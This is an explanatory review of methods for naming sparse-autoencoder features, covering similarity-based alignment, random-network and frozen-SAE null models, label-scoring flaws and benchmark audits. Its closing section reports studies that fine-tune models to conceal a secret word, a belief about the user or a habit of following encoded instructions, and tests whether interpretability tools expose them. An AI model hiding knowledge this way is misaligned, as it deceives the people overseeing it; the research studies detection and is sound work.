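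The common remedy is to start from many random plans and keep the result with the lowest objective value, which doesn't require knowing the true names. In most studies, researchers also add a term that makes the problem smoother by favouring plans with evenly spread weight, and they try many strengths of this term.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, measured how much the solver matters. They matched ten classes of image, such as "cat" and "airplane", to their names by comparing distances in an image network with distances in a language network. The usual solver, smoothed Gromov-Wasserstein, matched 33.5% of the classes correctly and never found the optimal assignment. Their own solver always found it and matched every class correctly. Poor results from the usual solver are therefore weak evidence that two distance tables have different structures.

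The assignment that best matches the two networks' similarities isn't always right. With a different language network, about 70% of the same ten classes got the correct name. Accuracy also fell as the number of classes grew, even though Schnaus and colleagues had used the true pairing to choose sets of classes that the two networks represented similarly. Accuracy would probably be lower with an arbitrary vocabulary.

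### Ninety-three colours

*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on human judgements. In the study, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated how different the two colours in each pair looked, from 0 to 7. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from the colours' numerical codes. For comparison, the study also used distances from two standard colour models, RGB and LAB.

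Kawakita and colleagues ran the solver 500 times for each comparison and kept the lowest-cost plan. They used the colours' identities only afterwards, to count how many of the 93 colours had their largest weight on the same colour in the other table. Random guessing would get 1.1% right. The correlations below do use the true pairing.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation between distances | Colours matched correctly |
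|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB's distances correlated with the human ratings almost as well as GPT-4's did, but alignment identified only 4 colours correctly with LAB, compared with 85 with GPT-4. So even when two tables correlate well, aligning them may not recover the names.

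The GPT-4 figure is now of historical interest because the version tested dates from March 2023. It measures the model's answers rather than its activations, so it doesn't show that features inside GPT-4 had the same arrangement. But it shows that similarity structure alone can identify dozens of items when two tables agree closely and have no strong symmetry.

### The THINGS objects

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, came closer to naming what is inside a network because they computed distances from its activations. They based the human distances on THINGS, which contains images of 1,854 objects and 4.7 million judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. They compared these distances with those in the final layers of 24 trained image networks and three untrained ones, again running the solver 500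 times for each.

They counted how often an object's largest weight fell on the same object, and how often it fell on any object in the same category, such as "animal" or "tool". The table gives the lowest-cost plans for the best networks of each type.

| What the network learned from | Same object | Same category |
|---|---|---|
| Images with captions (CLIP) | about 20% | about 50% |
| Images with class labels | about 10% | over 40% |
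| Images alone | chance | chance |
| Guessing | 0.05% | about 15% |

One CLIP network matched 26.2% of the objects correctly, roughly 490 times the rate for guessing. A method with that accuracy would still misname about three in four features.

The correlations again showed little of the difference. Several networks trained on images alone had a correlation of about 0.4 with the human distances, as did networks trained with class labels. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language helps networks learn a detailed, human-like arrangement of objects. They also point out that the odd-one-out task encourages people to judge by meaning instead of appearance, which favours networks trained with words.

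Choosing the plan by its cost worked less well here than for the colours. For most of the CLIP and label-trained networks, the lowest-cost plan was close to chance. Another plan often matched about 10% of the objects, but picking it out required knowing the answers. The solver may have missed the true minimum, or the true minimum may have had the wrong names. We can't tell which, because 1,854 objects have too many possible assignments to check them all.

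### Coarse matches and missing counterparts

In these studies, both tables listed the same items. A list of features and a list of concepts would rarely match so neatly.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, aligned image and text networks using separate sets of images and captions. Their method first matches 30 clusters in each space by their similarities, then refines the match with individual items. On average, about 15% of the wrong candidates ranked above the right one, compared with 50% for guessing. The alignment classified images into ten classes with 69.1% accuracy, compared with 37.3% for the earlier method by Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers with the same networks.

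By contrast, *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that Gromov-Wasserstein alignment and two similar methods were close to random at finding the right caption for an image. The two results may be compatible. If 15% of the wrong captions rank above the right one, then about 150 out of 1,000 do, so the method can find the right general subject but almost never the exact match. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* describes the same pattern in people, whose visual judgements and verbal descriptions of materials matched by category but not item by item.

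Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues could largely predict success from how similar the two spaces were. But they needed true pairs to measure that similarity, and they acknowledge that unpaired data alone can't yet show whether two spaces are similar enough to align. So someone naming features this way would not know in advance whether to trust the names.

Ordinary Gromov-Wasserstein alignment gives every feature a name, even if the right one isn't in the vocabulary, because every row of Γ must add up to 1/n. "Unbalanced" versions can leave items unmatched.

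*Optimal transport for automatic alignment of untargeted metabolomic data* (Breeur, Stepaniants and colleagues, 2024) tested an unbalanced version on chemical measurements from the blood of 499 newborns. The researchers split the data into two sets that shared 25%, 50% or 75% of their chemicals, added noise, and hid which chemicals were the same. The method found over 95% of the true matches, and over 80% of the matches it proposed were correct even at the lowest overlap. However, it also used each chemical's mass and the time it took to pass through the instrument, so the result doesn't show that similarities alone would have been enough.

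### What a test on SAE latents would have to plant

Nobody seems to have used Gromov-Wasserstein alignment to name SAE latents from a vocabulary of concepts. The closest work is *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026), which matches the latents of two SAEs trained on the same network's activations. It can compare latents directly, by direction or by when they fire, and it does not address labels.

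Their approach suggests how a plan could represent latents that don't match one-to-one. If one SAE has a latent for words starting with "L" and another splits it equally between "l" and "L", the plan sends half the weight to each. If the second SAE has absorbed "animal" into "dog", and dogs account for 40% of the squared activation of the first SAE's "animal" latent, the plan sends 40% of that latent's weight to the "dog" latent.

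A test with an answer key would need named concepts, human ratings of their similarity, and planted features whose distances follow those ratings. SynthSAEBench doesn't provide this. Its feature directions are random and nearly perpendicular, so almost all pairs are about the same distance apart. If all the distances in the three-colour example were equal, all six assignments would match perfectly.

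Measuring distance by how often features fire together would give more varied distances, but they might not match people's similarity ratings. "Dog" and "bird" never fire together if they are alternatives under "animal", yet people would rate them as fairly similar. The experimenter would therefore have to build the human ratings into the feature directions, then gradually add noise to find how much it takes before features are misnamed.

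The test should include one vocabulary with a known symmetry and one without. It should also have features with no matching concept, concepts with no matching feature, and latents that split, absorb or merge features, since real SAEs have all of these.

A network with random weights should go through the same process. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus and colleagues found that distances from untrained image networks, and even from raw pixels, agreed better with a language network's distances under the true pairing than under shuffled pairings. Images of related things often have similar colours and backgrounds, so some of the agreement between a network and human concepts can come from the input rather than from what the network has learned.

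## Why a high label score does not show that a concept was recovered

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so experimenters know, without planting any, that no label can correctly describe something it learned. They can also randomise parts of the sparse autoencoder or deliberately make a correct label wrong. A useful score should fall in all of these cases, but the usual scores often barely change.

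### Labelling random networks

Heap and colleagues ran the standard labelling procedure on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomised:** every weight is a random number, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix.
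- **Re-randomised except for embeddings:** the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.
- **Initial:** the model as it was before training.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs. The word "span" gets a different vector every time, so the activations contain no information about the text.

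Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested labels for 100 latents per SAE. The main measure was the fuzzing score, reported as an AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, but this gap narrowed as model size increased. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well.

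The noise control shows that the procedure doesn't give every set of activations a high score. The labels for the random networks predict when latents fire, so they must describe something in the text, most likely the identity of individual tokens. In a random network, "span" still has the same embedding every time it occurs. An SAE can learn a latent for that vector, and the label "the word 'span'" will be accurate.

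### How random layers preserve the input

Heap and colleagues use a toy model to explain how this information could survive many random layers. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of sparse features, a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …. If the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the output is

Wa = x₁(Wd₁) + x₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions have changed, but each feature still has the same strength on the same inputs. An SAE trained on the output could therefore find latents that fire exactly when the original features are active.

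They also compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the result through a small random network with ReLUs, because real layers are not linear. The network's inputs formed three arms, one per feature. Its outputs also formed three arms, with even fewer points between them.

Random layers may also create sparse structure. In a larger test, SAEs needed far less activity to reconstruct planted sparse features than to reconstruct random noise, but the difference was small after both had passed through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or created structure matters more in Pythia. Created structure could help explain the good reconstruction, but it can't explain the label scores by itself, because a label about text can predict a latent only if the latent depends on the text.

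Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that the labels are correct. They note that a random network still performs a simple computation, such as passing on the structure of its input, and that an SAE might describe this faithfully. This seems right. The label "the word 'span'" correctly predicts the latent's activations and arguably names what its direction represents. But it isn't evidence that the network learned anything, and the network doesn't use the information to produce sensible output.

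### A measure that separates trained from random networks

Heap and colleagues expected the latents of random networks to be simpler, so they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. They took the excerpts used for labelling and calculated each token's share pₜ of the latent's total activation. The token entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ.

With logarithms in base 2, a latent that fires only on "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. The two measures together distinguish the three kinds of network:

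| | Label score in large models | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | high | rises in later layers |
| Random | high | low, with no such rise |
| Noise control | near guessing | high throughout |

A high label score and high entropy together are more informative than high entropy alone, because they mean one short description covers many different tokens. Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, since a latent that fires at random also has high entropy.

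Trained networks have single-token latents as well. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million latents from five models, reports that single-token latents are concentrated in the first layer. If a late layer had many of them, that would be a reason to check whether the labels describe more than the input.

### The opposite result in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues had already tested a one-layer transformer with random weights in 2023, and their label scores clearly separated it from the trained one. The forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* quotes their description of the random network's latents. Many fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations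 for them.

A commenter in that discussion suggested that single-token latents explain the later result, since they are the easiest kind for a language model to label. A random network with enough of them will have a high average score. This explanation fits the entropy measurements.

It may also explain why model size matters. Heap and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 latents for each dimension of the activation. That makes about 262,000 latents for the largest model, roughly five times the size of Pythia's vocabulary, but only about 33,000 for the smallest. A wide SAE can have a separate latent for every token, while a narrower one has to combine some of them. Their SAEs also take as input the running vector that every layer adds to, which contains the token's embedding from the start. Bricken and colleagues used the outputs of a layer of neurons, where token identity is less directly available.

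The input also has to contain something easy to name. SAEs on random chess and Othello networks did far worse than those on trained networks because a list of moves doesn't directly show the board.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. Besides their synthetic experiment, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three baselines:

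- **Frozen decoder:** each latent writes a fixed random direction, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent responds to a fixed random direction, and training adjusts only its threshold and the direction it writes.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

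Three tests were used besides reconstruction. The label test had GPT-4o-mini write a label for a latent from up to 15 excerpts that strongly activated it, then sort 100 new excerpts, half of which activated the latent. The probing test had a classifier detect a known concept, such as the language of a text, from one latent. The editing test changed latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still answering that people in Paris speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

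The headline results were 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The separate results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 are more mixed:

| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
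| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder produced the headline probing figure but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder produced the headline editing figure but did worse at probing. Across all models and layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong, although many of the gaps are small.

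The editing score also has a high floor in some settings. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. This is probably because an edit with no effect preserves all the other facts, which earns about half the credit.

### Which random parts lower the label score

The label score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. In both frozen-decoder baselines, the encoder trained freely, so the SAEs that produced the high label scores had still learned something.

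Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, and the label score stayed at 0.790. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.694. Korznikov and colleagues found that only about 30% of latents with frozen random encoders had label scores above 0.7.

The label score fell when the encoder was random but not when the decoder was shuffled. The score therefore does not measure what a latent writes, which matters to anyone who uses labels to decide which latents to alter.

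### What the soft-frozen decoder shows

A soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE, in which each latent's direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, had a label score of 0.88, close to the 0.90 of the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions can't match the true features. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, and the chance that any of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Without a starting direction that close, no latent can move far enough to point exactly along the feature.

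A latent can still learn a lot within this limit. Suppose a latent starts in direction w₀ and a true feature has the perpendicular direction d. The latent can move to 0.8w₀ + 0.6d, which has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with the feature. In 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 is 29 standard deviations above chance. Under the strictest limit that Korznikov and colleagues tried, 0.95, a latent could still reach a cosine of 0.31 with the feature, and the SAE scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

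The baseline shows that label scores can be high without recovery, although it doesn't show that random directions are enough. If features were planted in this space and a cosine above 0.8 counted as recovery, a soft-frozen SAE would almost certainly recover none of them, because at most about 36% of a typical latent's squared length could lie along its feature. The SAE's label score would still be nearly as high as that of an SAE without this limit.

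Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures are insufficient to certify meaningful features, which is a weaker claim than that SAEs don't learn any.

### Making a correct label wrong

Some scores barely change even when the label itself becomes wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the first three. The table treats the neuron as a detector of whatever the label names, with precision and recall as defined earlier. (The paper uses the two names the other way round.)

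| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because every pet is an animal, and recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from narrower labels such as "dog" or "cat". People who judge a label only by whether it fits the strongest examples are measuring precision, so they will accept labels that are too broad.

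Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests, both of which start with the list of inputs that fit a correct label. In the missing-labels test, they remove a random half of the list to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they double the list by adding random inputs to imitate a label that is too broad. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

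Five of the 18 measures passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. Intersection over union is the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the label applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. The measures that failed included precision, recall, accuracy and AUC.

Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a latent fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs and its label fits exactly those. If the label also fit 100 wrong inputs, its F1 would fall from 1 to 0.67, but its accuracy would fall only to 0.999. SAE latents fire rarely by design, so this problem especially affects them.

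The choice of test examples can also make a good measure unreliable. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs evenly, correlation fell for 99.9% of real neurons in the extra-labels test. When they used 25 of the most strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones, it fell for only 60%. As with the label "years 2000 and 2001", a few random inputs seldom include one that shows the label is wrong. Bills and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues also used this kind of mixed sample. The balanced test of Korznikov and colleagues has a similar weakness, since its inactive excerpts are random too.

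Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose correct labels are known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They scored every pairing of neuron and candidate label and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation reached 0.88, F1 reached 0.81, and correlation with the biased sampling reached 0.66.

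A label should at least pass these tests, but passing them wouldn't show that a concept was recovered, because even in the random networks "the word 'span'" is an accurate label and deserves a high score on any of these measures.

### Labels that many latents share

A label can also be accurate without distinguishing its latent from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 latents from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other latent. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 latents.

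McCann also calculated how much a label reveals about which latent it belongs to. If nₐ of N latents have label a, the answer in bits is

log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ.

Identifying one of 722 latents takes 9.5 bits, and the labels supplied 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits leave a reader who knows the label about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely latents.

The 82.1% figure is probably too high for a typical SAE. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels are about singular or plural words, so the sample covers a narrow subject. It also combines two models and many layers, and most of the repeated labels occur in more than one layer. A network may well represent plural nouns in several layers, in which case the layer number would tell the latents apart. However, some of the experts' notes record differences that the labels omit. For example, one "plural nouns" latent fires in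 algebra and another in scientific text. McCann expects automated labels to repeat even more often but did not test this.

The usual scores can't detect when two latents share a label because they test each latent alone. Suppose one latent fires on medieval French poetry and another on modern French poetry, and both have the label "French poetry". Random inactive excerpts will rarely include the other kind of French poetry, so both labels will usually get excellent scores.

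A stricter test of each latent would catch this error, since both labels are too broad. It still couldn't detect that two latents write different directions if they fire on exactly the same inputs. McCann points out that such latents must get the same score if they have the same label, because the score depends only on the label and the firing pattern.

McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares each latent with its neighbours:

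1. Find the latents whose firing overlaps most with that of the latent being tested.
2. For each neighbour, collect pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates only the tested latent and the other activates only the neighbour.
3. Give a language model the tested latent's label and ask how likely the latent is to fire on each text.
4. Count how often it gives the higher probability to the right text.

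For the two poetry latents, the label "French poetry" would score about 0.5 because it fits both texts equally well, while "Medieval French poetry" would score close to 1. With four pairs for each of eight neighbours, the test needs 32 pairs per latent.

McCann has not yet run this test. It can't compare latents that always fire together, because no suitable pairs of texts exist. It also wouldn't show that a network is random, because labels like "the word 'span'" and "the word 'file'" are easy to tell apart in such a network.

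A proposal that requires less work is to divide each label's score by the number of latents that share it. This would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101, but a labeller could avoid the penalty by wording each label differently.

### Checking benchmarks against planted features

Researchers compare SAE designs with a standard set of tests called SAEBench, which includes the label score. Chanin's audit checked whether these tests favour SAEs that recover more of what the experimenter planted. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, with five designs and seven settings of L0, and built synthetic versions of three of the tests:

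- **Sparse probing** uses a few latents to predict whether a planted feature is active.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** checks, as described earlier, whether deleting one feature's latents leaves related features intact.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on data where two features always occur together, as if every doctor in the data were a man. It then deletes the latents for the unwanted feature and measures how much of the bias disappears.

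The table gives the rank correlation between each test and the MCC, which measures how well latents match the planted directions. These figures are for features that the SAEs had enough latents to represent.

| Test | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing was the most reliable, although it distinguished poorly between good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

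At its usual setting of 10 latents, TPP had no relation to the MCC. But its correlation with the MCC was 0.42 on rare features that the SAEs weren't expected to represent, where a good test should have shown no relation. SCR looks acceptable at 10 latents, but it ranked an artificial SAE with perfect recovery below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a version of the data where features fired 1.5 times as often, SCR's correlation with the MCC across five trained SAEs was −0.10. Both TPP and SCR scores can also fall as an SAE trains for longer. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests.

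Planted directions have no meaning to label, so the label score could be tested only on real models. Repeated runs on the same SAE gave similar results, but a difference of less than about 0.016 between two single runs was too small to be reliable. Among four SAEs with clearly different designs, the spread in label scores was only 1.8 times the fluctuation within a single training run.

### Null models to report

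A labelling study can run the same procedure on several null models. Each removes something different, so none can replace the others:

| Null model | What it removes | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors in place of token embeddings | All information about the text | The scoring procedure is faulty |
| Network with re-randomised weights | Everything the network learned | Labels may describe only the input |
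| SAE with a random encoder and the same L0 | Learned firing patterns | Random latents are easy to label |
| SAE with a frozen or shuffled decoder | Learned directions | The score doesn't depend on what latents write |
| Labels that are deliberately too broad or too narrow | The correct scope of the label | The measure or its test examples are too lenient |
| Labels swapped between latents with similar firing | The match between label and latent | Labels don't identify individual latents |

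Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen SAEs with the same data and settings as the real SAE, repeating the runs where possible, and comparing each measure separately. For random networks, the study should also report token entropy by layer, since the average label score may not show how they differ from trained networks.

The null score can serve as the floor in Garg's formula for probes. In Chanin's test, the trained SAE scored 0.790 and the random SAE, which gives the null score, scored 0.694. If a perfect score is 1, the trained SAE achieved (0.790 − 0.694)/(1 − 0.694), or 31%, of the possible improvement over the random one.

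## Whether the results carry over to natural models

Tests on planted features are useful only if they help predict how a tool will do on ordinary networks. The main argument that they do comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who treat SynthSAEBench as a minimum requirement on the grounds that a tool that fails there shouldn't be expected to succeed on ordinary networks. SAEs miss many features even when every feature is a single direction. This weakens the common defence that they do badly on language models because real features aren't single directions.

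The argument assumes that the synthetic test isn't harder than a language model in some way that matters. In support of the benchmark's realism, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that researchers had already seen in language models and that also appear on SynthSAEBench:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit SAEs have good reconstruction but poor latents.
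- SAE latents detect concepts less well than classifiers trained on the right answers.
- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.

Some of these patterns would appear in almost any data. A detector that fires more often usually gains recall and loses precision, and a classifier trained on the correct answers should beat an SAE trained without them. The rankings of SAE designs are more specific, but Matryoshka came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with different settings and a different measure. The language-model evidence on Matryoshka and matching pursuit also comes from SAEBench, and Chanin's audit found two of SAEBench's tests unreliable. The five matches make the benchmark more credible, but they would be stronger evidence if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had predicted them before anyone saw them in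 a language model.

### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a success

Failing a planted test can tell us more about a method than passing one, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all methods work on natural models, and these pass an easier, planted test 95% of the time. The other methods pass it half the time, because the test leaves out some of the difficulties that make them fail on natural models. A pass then raises the chance that a method works on natural models from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or 66%, while a failure lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or 9%.

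Failing a planted test is strong evidence that a method won't work on natural models only if the planted test is easier. If methods that work on natural models failed it 40% of the time, a failure would lower the chance that a method works on them only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44%. The datasets with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions are probably more crowded than a language model, so failures on them count for less than failures on SynthSAEBench.

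The experimenter also has to guess how many features are active and how often each one fires, and the results can depend heavily on how well a method's settings match those guesses. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments with 128 planted features in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but 23.4% at k = 50. Another method, designed to cover a chosen range of firing frequencies, recovered all the features when that range was right and 3.9% when it was wrong. A good or bad result may therefore be due to a setting that nobody would know how to choose for a language model.

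### What the planted tests leave out

Planted tests tend to include the difficulties that researchers already know about. SynthSAEBench has correlated features and trees because earlier studies showed that SAEs struggle with them. About two thirds of its features are in trees, which should favour Matryoshka SAEs, since their nested groups reduce absorption. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the depth of the trees, so the benchmark's exact settings don't explain the result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still name "unknown unknowns" as the most important limitation.

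Compiled programs also leave out the difficulty of scale. The model that best described the small planted circuits did worst on the circuit in Llama-3-8B.

Real features may also be curved or need several dimensions. Language models tend to arrange the days of the week in a circle. With seven evenly spaced days, a latent that points at Tuesday responds to Monday and Wednesday at 62% of its full strength, because the cosine of a seventh of a turn is 0.62. An SAE could give each day its own latent with a threshold above that level. The labels "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on would then be accurate, but they would leave out the order in which the model arranges the days.

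*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of finding concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days. The researchers call it a concept recovery benchmark, but they did not plant the concepts in the model. They chose six concepts, listed members of each, and had GPT-5 write sentences that end with one of those members. Each method uses the model's activations to find a region for the concept. The researchers then push the activations towards random points in that region, and another language model judges the resulting text. The score, from 0 to 2, is higher when the text is fluent, follows the prompt and mentions a wide range of members. It measures how well a region steers the model, which doesn't establish that the model represents the concept that way, and the benchmark doesn't test labels.

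On the small model Gemma-3-1B, SAE directions scored 0.99, while flat regions centred on the concept's average activation scored between 1.54 and 1.59. Much of the gap on this model probably comes from the choice of centre rather than from the SAE directions themselves, because the SAE's region was centred on zero and even random directions around the concept's average scored 1.39. Random directions did substantially worse on the other three models. The evidence that curves help is mixed. For days of the week, a curve fitted through all seven scored higher than the best flat region on Gemma-3-27B (1.93 against 1.84), about the same on Qwen-3.5-4B and lower on Llama-3.1-8B (1.71 against 1.81).

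### Images that differ in one attribute

Experimenters can know part of the answer in a natural model if they control how two inputs differ. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built two sets of paired images. In synCUB, an image generator changes one attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, without changing the bird's identity, pose or background. In synCOCO, the generator removes one kind of object from a scene, such as every umbrella. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

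They trained SAEs on the activations of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. They matched each attribute with up to three latents using ordinary, human-annotated photographs, and treated the attribute as detected if any of its latents fired. They then checked whether these latents responded to the edits. Suppose in 100 pairs where "plain" becomes "spotted", the latents for "spotted" switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, a net change of +0.35. The latents for "plain" switch off in 30 and on in 10, a net change of −0.20. The perturbation score is the first change minus the second, which here is 0.55 out of a possible 2.

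The perturbation score was close to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, as it should be. But a common measure of whether each latent responds to similar images barely changed.

For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with people's annotations mostly improved as the number of latents grew from 128 to 4,096, but the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. For the scenes, perturbation scores also fell at large sizes in three of the four SAE designs, despite good matches. A latent can match an attribute in photographs because it responds to something that often appears with the attribute, such as a background. Changing only the attribute exposes this. Such a match is easier to find by accident when there are more latents to choose from. Splitting may also contribute, since three latents cover less of an attribute that a large SAE has divided among many.

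These results suggest that correlated concepts, which Rane and colleagues built into simulated images, also cause problems for SAEs on natural networks. The results don't test generated labels, because people supplied the attribute names.

### One language in two scripts

People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one into the other without losing anything. A latent labeled "political leaders" should therefore fire equally often on both versions of a sentence. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian.

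The test used Gemma-3-27B, published SAEs and labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents. Karne first selected latents that fired at the end of both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, which makes it likely that they respond to meaning. He kept those whose labels describe content and counted how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
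|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average for Serbian is 30.1%, about four times the English figure and twice the Russian one. These ratios are probably too high, because Karne chose latents that had already fired on an English and a Russian version of each sentence. The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have this problem. Latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin at layer 53, but missed both about equally often at layer 16.

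Karne attributes the misses to the latents rather than the labelling model, partly because labels from two different models gave almost the same ratios. That agreement is weak evidence, since the labels only determined which latents stayed in the test, and dropping this filter made no clear difference. But the conclusion is sound, because the misses happened when latents failed to fire. Users could still have learned about the misses from a better label.

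The cause is less clear. The model may represent these concepts less strongly in Cyrillic, which is rarer in web text, or another latent may fire instead, as happens in absorption. The SAEs also had an L0 of only 10 to 20, and experiments with planted features show that too low an L0 can make latents fire at the wrong times. SynthSAEBench has no equivalent test, because each of its features has the same direction wherever it occurs.

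### Behaviours planted by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further, lets experimenters teach a language model something specific while it otherwise keeps its natural features. They know what they taught the model but not where the model stores it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model trained to give hints about the word "smile" without ever saying it. An existing SAE had a latent for "smile" that fired strongly during a response that didn't contain the word.

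Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether such latents help someone discover a model's secret. They planted a secret word, a belief about the user's gender, or a habit of following encoded instructions. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret. In most settings, it guessed better with labels of active latents than with only the replies of the model with the secret, though single words read from the activations helped more. Labels from the original model, which had no secret, generally didn't help.

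In an earlier version of the experiment, the training data for the secret-word models contained no unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the interpretability tools unrealistically effective. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated chat data to prevent this. A planted behaviour can be easier to find than a natural one because of how the experimenters planted it.

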